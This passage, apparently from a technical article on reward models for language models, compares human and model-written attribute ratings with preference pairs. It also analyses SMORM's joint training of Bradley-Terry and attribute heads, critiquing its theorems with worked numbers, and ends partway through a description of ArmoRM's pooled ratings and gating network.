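The finished dataset is built from about 320,000 ratings, since three people rated each of the 21,362 answers on five attributes. If three people had compared the same answers in pairs, they would have made about 32,000 judgements, a tenth as many. Half of the annotations were thrown away, so the annotators may have produced more than 600,000 ratings in total.

The difference in price is probably much smaller than tenfold. An annotator reads the prompt and both answers in either case, and reading and checking facts probably takes longer than choosing five numbers. Wang and colleagues don't report how long either task took. Comparisons also waste some of the work, because a pair with no clear winner is useless for the Bradley-Terry loss, even though two answers that both deserve a 3 are good examples for regression.

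People agree only a little more on comparisons than on helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.843 for comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers, against 0.791 for helpfulness ratings at the same stage of cleaning. The gap is much larger for ratings of complexity and coherence, which both have a kappa of 0.43.

I would expect the bigger reason for the imbalance to be that ratings can become pairs, but pairs can't become ratings.

 

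Attribute labels are scarcer than preference data because someone has to set out to collect them, whereas nearly every kind of feedback can be turned into preference pairs. Four rated answers to one prompt can yield six pairs, and any ranking or vote can yield more.

The need for expertise limits the supply further. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA set out to cover code, science and 13 languages besides English, which HelpSteer2 had left out. They recruited over 6,400 annotators, and required a relevant degree for science, work experience for code and fluency for the other languages. They collected overall preferences between responses rather than attribute ratings, so the attribute ratings still have HelpSteer2's gaps in code and other languages.

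### How the datasets compare in size

Language models can rate far more answers than people can. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing about a million ratings. They gave GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once, along with written standards for each score, and required it to give its reasons. Prometheus, another dataset with ratings from GPT models, has about 200,000 answers.

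Preference datasets are larger still. The Skywork-Reward collection has about 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes its successor, which has 40 million pairs, 26 million of which passed through a curation process. In that process, people checked quality, while language models guided by the human labels handled most of the pairs.

| Dataset | Kind of label | Size | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
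| HelpSteer2 | Five attributes | 21,362 answers | People |
| Prometheus | Attribute scores | About 200,000 answers | GPT models |
| UltraFeedback | Four attributes | 255,864 answers | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Pairs | 40,476 pairs | People |
| Skywork-Reward | Pairs | About 80,000 pairs | People and language models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Pairs | 40 million pairs, 26 million curated | People and language models |

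The curated Skywork pairs outnumber the HelpSteer2 pairs by more than 2,000 to one. They seem to help small backbones most. A 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. Nobody can run the same experiment with human attribute ratings, because no dataset of them is nearly large enough.

Ratings from GPT-4 have known faults. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the best reward models, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. This bias matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 was one of the 17 models whose answers it rated. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict what companies can do with the ratings.

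The way a model gives its ratings also matters. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on preferences from the average of the four attribute ratings, and another on preferences from a single overall rating. The two were nearly level on three of four human preference datasets, but on the fourth, a set of questions answered with web search, the averaged ratings gave 65.2% accuracy and the overall rating 62.0%. Finer ratings may be more precise, but the gain may instead come from GPT-4 having seen all four answers together when it rated the attributes and only one at a time when it gave the overall rating.

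### How far attribute-only models fall behind

Zhang and colleagues trained attribute-only models on two small backbones, Google's Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, and set them against models trained only on pairs from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. These are the RewardBench scores, where guessing gives about 50:

| Backbone | Attribute labels | Attribute-only score | Preference pairs | Pair-only score |
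|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback, 240,000 | 50.6 | 400,000 | 68.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HelpSteer2, 20,000 | 55.8 | 40,000 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback, 240,000 | 76.3 | 400,000 | 76.3 |
| Mistral-7B | HelpSteer2, 20,000 | 66.0 | 40,000 | 68.5 |

With Gemma, the attribute-only models trail by 17.6 and 8.4 points. With Mistral, the gap is 2.5 points on the small datasets and disappears on the large ones.

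Zhang and colleagues blame the deficit on the shortage of good labels. The Mistral results fit that explanation, since more labels raised the score and closed the gap. But the Gemma results don't fit it, because the model with 12 times as many labels did worse and scored at chance. The UltraFeedback ratings do contain usable information, since Mistral scored 76.3 with the same ratings. Either Gemma's 2-billion-parameter backbone couldn't extract that information, or the training settings didn't suit Gemma with these ratings.

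A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of the data from that of the format. On a Llama backbone with 3 billion parameters, a model trained on UltraFeedback ratings scored 50.0. Converting those ratings into pairs and training a Bradley-Terry model gave 52.9, and training on the 80,000 Skywork pairs gave 65.8. The change of data therefore added about 13 points, compared with about 3 for the change of format. Much of the apparent weakness of attribute models on small backbones may come from their training datasets.

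Zhang and colleagues copied the pair-only scores in this comparison from an earlier paper instead of training those models themselves, so differences in training could account for some of the gaps.

Models with the same average score can differ widely by category. With Mistral and the larger datasets, both kinds of model averaged 76.3, but the attribute-only model led on harder chat by 65.1 to 52.4 and trailed on safety by 68.6 to 86.7. It trailed on safety in all four comparisons, by 9 to 28 points. Neither dataset includes safety among its training labels. The HelpSteer2 annotators did mark answers as safe or unsafe, but this was not one of the five ratings. Collecting more ratings of the same attributes might therefore not help much with safety.

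Large backbones make up for much of this. Wang and colleagues trained on the same 20,000 HelpSteer2 answers and scored 88.8 with 70 billion parameters and 92.0 with 340 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on safety, even though HelpSteer2 doesn't focus on it. These models had other advantages besides size, including attribute weights chosen on RewardBench itself, so the rise from 55.8 to 92.0 doesn't measure the effect of size alone. It shows that 20,000 answers can be enough, though Wang and colleagues cautioned that smaller models might give different results.

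### Do 20,000 human ratings beat 240,000 model ratings?

Zhang and colleagues argue that quality matters more than quantity, citing their Gemma results of 55.8 with HelpSteer2 and 50.6 with UltraFeedback. With Mistral, UltraFeedback leads by about twice as much, 76.3 to 66.0. The order also reverses on RM-Bench, where HelpSteer2 leads 51.8 to 50.2 with Gemma but trails 52.0 to 57.2 with Mistral.

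The Mistral result deserves more weight. Both Gemma models are so close to chance overall that comparing them shows little, and the one trained on human ratings scored only 39.0 on harder chat, well below chance. With Mistral, both datasets produced a model that had learned something, and the larger dataset produced the better one.

Even so, the experiment can't tell us whether people or GPT-4 give better ratings, because almost everything else differs too:

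- UltraFeedback has 12 times as many answers, from a much more varied pool of models.
- The prompts differ. UltraFeedback includes questions designed to test truthfulness and a wide range of standard language tasks, while HelpSteer2 consists almost entirely of ShareGPT conversations without code.
- All four UltraFeedback attributes describe good qualities, so their average is a sensible overall score. Two of the five HelpSteer2 attributes describe style. Zhang and colleagues' basic method averages all the attributes, which gives complexity and verbosity 40% of the weight, where Wang and colleagues gave them none.
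- RewardBench's harder chat questions favour models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

A fair test would have GPT-4 rate the HelpSteer2 answers on the same five attributes, then train one model on each set of ratings. It would also need a newer rater, because the GPT-4 of 2023 is far behind current models.

### How weak attribute scores fail on RM-Bench

RM-Bench shows how a weak attribute model fails. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, explains that the benchmark has every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine combinations. The correct answer is more elaborate in the three Easy combinations, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the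 three Hard ones. A model that simply rewards length does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that two well-known multi-attribute models score relatively low on Easy and Normal pairs. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B scores 81.0 on Easy, 71.4 on Normal and 56.1 on Hard, and the smaller ArmoRM scores 82.5, 70.8 and 50.1. Seven single-output models score 82.2 to 89.9 on Easy, 71.5 to 74.7 on Normal and 44.0 to 53.0 on Hard. The deficit on Normal pairs is slight. Nemotron's profile looks more like a strength than a fault, because it has the smallest drop from Easy to Hard of all nine models, as we would expect from a model that relies less on style.

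Their explanation is easier to test on a weaker model. When a multi-attribute model compares two answers, the gap between their overall scores is

gap = weighted differences in helpfulness, correctness and coherence + weighted differences in complexity and verbosity.

On a Normal pair the styles match, so the second part should be close to zero. But if the predictions of complexity and verbosity are noisy, it won't be close to zero and can outweigh a small difference in correctness.

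Suppose two plain answers of equal length explain why the sky is blue, and one wrongly says that blue light scatters less than red. The model's scores for the correct answer differ from those for the wrong one by +0.3 for helpfulness, +0.4 for correctness, 0 for coherence, −1.0 for complexity and −0.2 for verbosity. These differences add up to −0.5, an average of −0.1, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The three quality scores were right, but an error in the complexity score reversed the result. With the weights that Wang and colleagues used, which ignore complexity and verbosity, the correct answer would score higher by 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52.

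The numbers in this example are invented, but an error of that size is common. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 alone and measured the same differences, correct answer minus wrong answer, across RM-Bench:

| Pairs | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all: mean | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Normal, all: variance | 0.83 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
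| Normal, ranked correctly: mean | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Normal, ranked wrongly: mean | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Easy, ranked wrongly: mean | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Hard, ranked wrongly: mean | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.48 | −0.75 | −0.19 |

A variance of 1.29 for complexity corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.14. If the differences follow a bell curve, complexity favours the wrong answer by at least one point in about one in seven Normal pairs.

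We can also calculate p, the share of Normal pairs the model ranked correctly. The overall mean for helpfulness must satisfy 0.08 = 0.41p − 0.31(1 − p), which gives p = 0.54, and the other attributes give almost the same value. The same calculation gives about 69% for Easy pairs and 40% for Hard ones, so this model favours elaborate answers.

That fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a longer correct answer loses points for its style, but only for the Hard pairs. In the Hard pairs that the model got wrong, helpfulness and correctness were nearly neutral, and complexity accounted for most of the error. In the Easy pairs that it got wrong, complexity favoured the correct answer by 0.40, while helpfulness and correctness favoured the incorrect one.

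On Normal pairs, noise in the style scores is only part of the problem. The five means differ by 0.72, 0.71, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.22 between correctly and wrongly ranked pairs. Complexity and verbosity contribute 29% of the total, and the three quality scores contribute the rest. The correctness score is the worst of the five. In every pair, only one answer contains an error, yet the average difference in predicted correctness is 0.00, and this difference has the largest variance of any attribute.

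Giving complexity and verbosity no weight would therefore fix the result for the answer about the blue sky, but the model would still do little better than chance. Helpfulness alone, with a mean difference of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.91, would rank about 53% of Normal pairs correctly. The quality scores have to improve, and they did when Zhang and colleagues trained the attribute head together with a Bradley-Terry head on 40,000 preference pairs. The mean difference in correctness rose from 0.00 to 0.43, and the variance in complexity fell from 1.29 to 0.11.

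## How can one network learn from preference pairs and attribute labels together?

Zhang and colleagues' Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM) puts a Bradley-Terry head and an attribute head on the same backbone and trains all three together. They also tried training one reward model on preference pairs, which are plentiful, and another on attribute labels, which are scarce, then averaging their scores. This required running every answer through two large networks, and the weak attribute model made the average score worse.

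In the paper's experiments, both heads ranked answers better than separately trained models. The paper proves two theorems to explain the gain, but they explain little of it.

### One backbone and two heads

Let f be the feature vector that the backbone produces, r_s the Bradley-Terry head's score, and r_m the average of the attribute head's outputs. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

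loss = average over pairs of −log σ(r_s of chosen − r_s of rejected) + average over rated answers of the squared errors, summed over the attributes.

Preference pairs train the Bradley-Terry head, rated answers train the attribute head, and both train the shared backbone. Each head can therefore benefit from the other's data only through the backbone. If the backbone were frozen, the loss would split into two independent problems, and each head would turn out the same as if it were trained alone.

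The two datasets don't have to cover the same answers or even the same subjects. For most of their ranking experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined pairs from Unified-Feedback with ratings from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. A run on 40,000 samples took about 16 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

By default, both losses have a weight of 1, which doesn't give them equal influence. A Bradley-Terry head that gives both answers in a pair the same score has a loss of 0.69. If the ratings keep their scale of 0 to 4, an attribute head that predicts the average HelpSteer2 ratings for every answer has a loss of about 4.7, the sum of the variances of the five attributes. The attribute labels may therefore have the larger effect on the backbone, at least early in training.

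The trained network offers three ways to score an answer:

- SMORM-F uses the Bradley-Terry head alone.
- SMORM-L uses the average of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both heads.

SMORM-M averages the scores from its Bradley-Terry and attribute heads, but Bradley-Terry scores can spread much more widely than predicted ratings. Suppose the Bradley-Terry head scores answer A 3 points above answer B, while the attribute head scores B 0.4 points above A. The average puts A ahead by 1.3 points. Unless a developer rescales the scores first, the head with the wider spread will mostly determine which answer SMORM-M scores higher.

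NVIDIA's researchers trained on ratings first and then on comparisons, which gave a single-output model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, designed a head that can learn from either kind of label, but they trained one model on 569,000 samples with ratings on up to 19 attributes and a separate model on 273,000 pairs. The pairs had no ratings, so the researchers invented target scores that put each chosen answer one point above the rejected one.

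*TryOnReward* (2026) is closer to SMORM. It describes a reward model for images of people virtually trying on clothes. It adds rating prediction to pairwise training because a comparison doesn't show how good either image is or how much better one is than the other. People rated the compared images from 1 to 5, so training can also push the difference between two predicted ratings towards the difference between the human ratings. SMORM has no such term, and couldn't use one when its pairs and ratings cover different answers.

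### A floor under the attribute score

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem links the two scores of any answer:

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A high pairwise score thus guarantees a certain minimum for the average attribute score.

The derivation starts by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss that pushes the gap between chosen and rejected answers towards 1. Let δ be the feature vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let μ be the average of δ over all pairs. The training objective is then to minimise the average of (w_S · δ − 1)², where w_S holds the weights of the Bradley-Terry head. Setting the gradient to zero gives

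w_S = S⁻¹μ,

where S is the average of δδᵀ, a matrix that records how the features vary across pairs. Ordinary regression on the ratings gives a similar solution for the attribute head. Averaged over the attributes, its weights are

w_A = M⁻¹b,

where M is the average of ffᵀ over the rated answers, and b is the average of f times the answer's mean rating.

Both scores are now linear functions of the same features, with r_s = w_S · f and r_m = w_A · f. The next step splits the attribute weights into a multiple of the pairwise weights and a remainder:

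w_A = c × w_S + v.

We choose c so that v · μ = 0, meaning that the remainder v contributes nothing, on average, to the gap between chosen and rejected answers. This gives c = (w_A · μ)/(w_S · μ), the average gap in attribute score between chosen and rejected answers divided by the average gap in pairwise score. If chosen answers lead on average by 0.5 on the attribute score and by 2.0 on the pairwise score, c is 0.25.

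Multiplying the split by f gives r_m = c × r_s + v · f. Zhang and colleagues assume that feature vectors have a maximum length, so v · f can't fall below some limit −ε, and the inequality follows. They also assume that pairwise and attribute scores are positively related overall, so c can't be negative. This second assumption is plausible because people usually prefer answers that are more helpful and correct.

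Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good Bradley-Terry head can guide the attribute head's preferences, but a floor on the attribute score doesn't guarantee that the two heads rank two answers in the same order. Suppose c = 0.25, ε = 0.5, and answers A and B have pairwise scores of 4 and 3. The floors are then 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The proof also limits v · f from above, to 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B. Attribute scores of 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B satisfy all four limits but rank B higher. The theorem guarantees the same order only if c times the gap in pairwise score exceeds 2ε, which here means a gap of more than 4 points.

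The constant ε is also likely to be far too large for the floor to matter. The proof rescales the features so that δ has a mean square of 1 in every direction. Mistral-7B's feature vectors have 4,096 entries, so the mean squared length of δ becomes 4,096. Some pair must then differ by a length of at least √4,096 = 64, and at least one of its two answers must have a rescaled feature vector with a length of 32 or more. The proof obtains ε by multiplying the maximum length by the size of the remainder. If g is the typical (root-mean-square) gap in attribute score between chosen and rejected answers, and ρ is the correlation between the two heads' gaps, calculated without subtracting the means, then

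ε ≥ 32 × g × √(1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.9, ε is at least 14 times the typical gap, and even with a correlation of 0.99, it is 4.5 times the gap. The remainder could be much smaller on the answers that policies actually write, but the theorem doesn't show this, so it would have to be measured.

The rescaling is also a problem because it divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of S, so ε grows without limit as the features' variation in any direction approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, on the grounds that the feature space has more dimensions than the data need. But unused dimensions make eigenvalues zero, so having extra dimensions is a reason to expect the problem.

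Experiments on smaller networks suggest that training can cause this. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues trained networks on six regression datasets, covering simulated robots, driving and guessing people's ages from photographs. By the end of training, the feature vectors had collapsed to about as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict, which ranged from one to three. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports the same collapse in layers before the last.

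The collapse disappeared when Andriopoulos and colleagues set weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, to zero. Reward models also train for only a pass or two over their data, so their features may not collapse as far. If they did collapse to the five directions that predict the attributes, the pairwise score would become a weighted sum of the attribute scores. That would be a much tighter link between the two heads than the theorem establishes.

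Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the squared loss is a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that both losses lead to weights pointing in the same direction, which isn't true in general. The Bradley-Terry loss depends mostly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just correctly, while the squared loss also penalises gaps larger than 1. If the features separate every chosen answer from its rejected partner, the Bradley-Terry weights keep growing and never reach a solution. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives a convergence theory for Bradley-Terry reward models themselves, so it needs no such substitution. The split into c × w_S + v works for any two sets of weights with a positive average pairwise gap, so the inequality still holds with a different c.

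But this also means the inequality has very little to do with joint training, which works by changing the features, while the derivation assumes they are fixed. The inequality holds for any two linear heads on the same bounded features, including heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, where training one cannot improve the other.

Finally, r_m is the average of the network's own predictions for all its attributes. With the HelpSteer2 attributes, an answer can therefore stay above the floor if its verbosity and complexity scores rise while its correctness score falls. It can also stay above the floor if the network overestimates its correctness.

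### Does the second task reduce error?

The second theorem, which does cover the shared backbone, states that with enough data, training on both tasks gives both heads a lower mean squared error than training on only one.

The argument rests on Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown parameter can be estimated from data. Suppose we weigh a parcel 100 times on a scale whose readings have an error variance of 1. Each reading contributes 1/1 = 1 to the information, so the total is 100 and the variance of our estimate is 1/100 = 0.01. If we add 50 readings from a second scale with an error variance of 2, they contribute 50/2 = 25, so the total rises to 125 and the variance falls to 1/125 = 0.008. The less precise scale still helps because information adds up and can't be negative.

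For a reward model, the unknowns are the backbone's parameters, and the information becomes a matrix:

joint information = information from one task + information from the other.

Each label contributes according to how strongly the predicted score responds to the parameters, divided by the variance of the label's noise. More information means less variance in the estimated parameters, and therefore in the scores. The mean squared error of a score is

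squared bias + variance + label noise.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the bias is approximately zero and that the label noise is the same for every training method. Under these assumptions, lower variance means lower error.

The parcel example shows what happens when the assumption of zero bias fails. Suppose the second scale reads 0.2 too high. It supplies 25 of the 125 units of information, so the combined estimate is too high by 0.2 × 25/125, or 0.04. Adding the variance and the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 0.008 + 0.0016 = 0.0096, slightly better than the 0.01 from the first scale alone. With 100 times as many readings on both scales, the first scale alone has an error of 0.0001, while the combined estimate has an error of 0.00008 + 0.0016, or about 0.0017, which is about 17 times as large. More data reduce the variance but not the bias, so the second scale improves the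 estimate when data are scarce but makes it worse when they are plentiful. The theorem is about the limit of plentiful data.

SMORM relies on the assumption that a single set of backbone parameters is correct for predicting both HelpSteer2's ratings and Unified-Feedback's preferences. But the best features for one task may not be the best for the other. A backbone with billions of parameters may have room for both sets of features, which would make the assumption more reasonable. However, if it used separate parts of the network for each task, the second task would contribute little information about the first.

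The proof also overstates how much information the second task adds. To show that variance falls in every direction, Zhang and colleagues need information to increase in every direction, but they establish this only along the direction that most affects the pairwise score. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 answers with five ratings each, so its labels can add information in at most 100,000 of the roughly 7 billion directions in Mistral-7B's parameter space. With so few labels, the information matrices have no inverses, but the standard formula for the variance uses one. The argument supports only the weaker claim that an additional task can't reduce the information.

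The proof also simplifies the setting by treating both heads as regressions with normally distributed noise, although the first head learns from comparisons. It relies on a positive correlation between the overall score and the attributes, but the formula contains only squared terms, so a negative correlation would add as much information as an equally strong positive one.

The assumption of zero bias matters most for over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit a consistent error much more easily than a random one. If annotators in both datasets overrate long answers, joint training will estimate that bias more precisely, and the policy will still learn to write long answers.

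A lemma connects this result about squared error to the ranking of pairs. For a pair of answers, let e_A and e_B be the errors in their predicted scores. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the error in the predicted preference probability is at most |e_A − e_B|/4. Zhang and colleagues then bound the typical difference between the errors by √(2 × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The exact relation is

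average of (e_A − e_B)² = 2 × MSE − 2 × average of (e_A × e_B).

The lemma's factor is therefore correct only if the errors on the two answers aren't negatively correlated.

The lemma fails, for example, when two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low. The MSE is 1, so the lemma bounds the error in probability at √2/4, or 0.35. But the true preference probability is 0.5, and the predicted gap of 2 gives a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, so the error is 0.38. Replacing √(2 × MSE) with 2 × √MSE corrects the lemma and makes the bound 41% larger. Errors of this kind arise easily when a reward model overrates an elaborate answer and underrates a short one.

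A second difficulty with the lemma is that preference pairs don't fix the constant offset of Bradley-Terry scores, which affects the MSE but not the rankings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore recommends judging such models by their accuracy on unseen pairs, their calibration and their effects in use, and warns against reading raw scores as absolute values. A low MSE is sufficient but not necessary for accurate preference probabilities, and training on pairs doesn't particularly push a model towards one.

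### How much better the heads rank answers

The experiments are better evidence for joint training than the theorems. These are RewardBench scores for each head trained alone and for the same kind of head in SMORM, where the attribute score is a plain average:

| Backbone | Preference pairs | Ratings | Pairwise head alone | Pairwise head in SMORM | Attribute head alone | Attribute head in SMORM |
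|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

All eight comparisons favour joint training. The attribute head gains most with Mistral-7B and the smaller datasets, by 13.9 points. In that setting, its RM-Bench score rises by 12.4 points, from 52.0 to 64.4, compared with 2.3 to 5.4 points in the other three settings.

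The two heads don't rank answers equally well. With Gemma, the attribute head trails the pairwise head of the same network by 9.2 points on the larger datasets and 5.6 on the smaller ones. A lower bound on the attribute score evidently doesn't give the attribute head the pairwise head's ability to rank. With Mistral, the attribute head is slightly ahead.

Nearly all of the 13.9-point gain comes from two of RewardBench's four categories. The attribute head's score rises from 71.8 to 94.4 on chat and from 54.3 to 83.6 on safety, but by only 1.7 points each on harder chat and reasoning. HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings, so the backbone probably learned about safety from the preference pairs. With UltraFeedback's ratings, joint training lowers the attribute head's score on harder chat by 1.7 points with Gemma and 4.1 with Mistral.

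It is harder to tell how much the attribute labels help the pairwise head, because the pair-only scores come from an earlier paper. That paper introduced GRM, which uses no attribute labels and keeps training the backbone to generate text while it learns to score answers. In the table's four settings, GRM's best variant scores 71.5, 69.5, 79.5 and 76.4, each within 1.5 points of SMORM's pairwise head. Most of the improvement over a plain Bradley-Terry model is therefore available without attribute labels, although choosing the best of GRM's four variants after seeing the scores slightly favours GRM.

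SMORM's lead is larger on some other tests. With 400,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings and a Gemma backbone, its pairwise head ranks 76.0% of unseen Unified-Feedback pairs correctly, compared with 73.8% for GRM and 72.1% for plain Bradley-Terry. On HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three models score 83.2%, 79.6% and 73.4%. On pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, SMORM and GRM tie at 73.4%, and an average of three plain Bradley-Terry models scores slightly higher, at 73.7%.

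Joint training also gives the network more text to learn from, which could explain a gain even if the ratings were useless. A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues controls for this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 backbone on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and adding HelpSteer2 ratings only for answers already in those pairs. The pairwise head's RewardBench score rose from 65.8 to 69.6, and the new information can only have come from the ratings. Averaging the attribute scores with the pairwise head's score reduced the result to 66.8.

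Another test with this backbone used preference pairs derived from the ratings themselves, so joint training added no new labels. The attribute head's score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the Bradley-Terry loss rather than from additional data.

However, both experiments start from weak models. Zhang and colleagues list a GRM model, also a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3.2 family, that scores 90.9 on RewardBench, 25 points higher than their own pair-only model. The two models were trained differently, but a gap that large suggests that the pair-only model performs well below what its backbone can achieve. A method that improves a poorly trained model may add much less to a well-trained one.

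### How sensitive the result is to the loss weight

Zhang and colleagues tested four weights for the attribute loss (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), using 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2. At 0.1 and 1, each head beat a model trained only on its own kind of data. At 0.01, the attribute head did slightly worse than an attribute-only model, presumably because its labels hardly influenced the backbone. At 10, the pairwise head did slightly worse than a pair-only model. A developer therefore doesn't need to tune the weight precisely, although four widely spaced values show its effect only roughly.

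They ran GRM with the same four weights and got scores from about 45 to 65, always below the plain Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that GRM is unstable. But GRM's published scores for the same number of pairs, which they quote elsewhere in the paper, are mostly above the plain model's. The four weights also included 0.01, the weight they say they used for GRM. Their runs don't reproduce the published results, so the runs are poor evidence that SMORM is more stable.

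### The 7-billion-parameter model that beat a 70-billion one

The paper's best-known result is that a SMORM model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's researchers trained from Llama 3 on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. Zhang and colleagues first published this result in July 2025 and repeat it in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version.

| Model | Parameters | Answers with attribute labels | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
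|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 340 billion | 20,000 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 585,400 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
| SMORM, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 20,000 | 94.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| SMORM, Mistral | 7 billion | 20,000 | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 20,000 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

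The Nemotron row differs from the one in the July 2025 paper, which puts the overall score in the first column and shifts every category score one place to the right. The reasoning score, 93.7, therefore appears to be the overall score. The four category scores average 92.0, the figure Zhang and colleagues also give in their discussion of RM-Bench. The 7-billion-parameter model is thus 3.0 points behind Nemotron, not 4.7.

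SMORM's lead of 0.2 points over the 70-billion-parameter model is too small to show that it is better, since the standard error is about 0.6. A tie with a model ten times its size would be more impressive if the two had been trained and tuned in the same way. SMORM learned from 40,000 preference pairs as well as the ratings, while the larger model learned only from the ratings and had its attribute weights tuned on RewardBench itself.

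With the same backbone and data, a plain average of the attribute scores reaches only 79.9. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 89.0 by adding a gating network, which sets the weight of each attribute, and training it on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The largest improvement was on harder chat, from 61.8 to 80.5. The preference pairs therefore helped the attribute score twice, first in training the backbone and then in setting the weights.

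A 70-billion-parameter model can score higher than 88.8 with these ratings. NVIDIA's later five-attribute model, which started from Llama 3.1, scored 92.4.

The 8-billion-parameter SMORM model scores 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, with about one-sixteenth of the data, counting both the rated answers and the examples used to train each gating network. SMORM also had a newer backbone and different preference pairs, so its labels may not fully explain this result. Its pairs came from the Skywork collection, whose developers trained their own 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from Llama 3.1. That model scores 93.1 without an attribute head.

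## Can frozen features and model-written ratings make up for missing human labels?

A developer with many preference pairs but few attribute labels can train the backbone on the pairs, freeze it, and then fit small attribute heads on the labels. SMORM instead trains on both at once. A head has thousands of weights while the backbone has billions, so it needs far fewer labels, and a language model can supply them if people can't.

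In a 2026 test of this approach, model-written ratings of 18,800 answers raised average benchmark accuracy by about five points. Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the five attribute ratings with their average, so splitting the ratings into attributes added little. Language models also tend to make the same errors when they rate answers, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove those errors.

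### ArmoRM's pooled ratings

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early and well-known example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took the backbone of a trained Bradley-Terry model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, ran every rated answer through it and stored the feature vectors. They then fitted the attribute heads by linear regression, which needed no graphics processor.

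The ratings came from eight public datasets with about 585,000 samples and 19 attributes in total. UltraFeedback and Prometheus, which both contain ratings from GPT models, supplied three quarters of the samples. The researchers rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate if they came from different datasets, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, because the raters had followed different instructions.

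No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so the loss for each answer leaves out its unrated attributes. With a frozen backbone and linear heads, training amounts to 19 separate regressions. Pooling the datasets adds attributes without adding many labels for each one. The verbosity head, for example, was trained on only the 35,000 HelpSteer samples.

A gating network combines the 19 scores using weights it computes from the prompt's features. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Safety can therefore get more weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks a maths question. Wang and colleagues trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on more than 970,000 preference pairs, keeping the backbone and heads frozen.

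Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel this out. The researchers therefore corrected each score before weighting it:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score.

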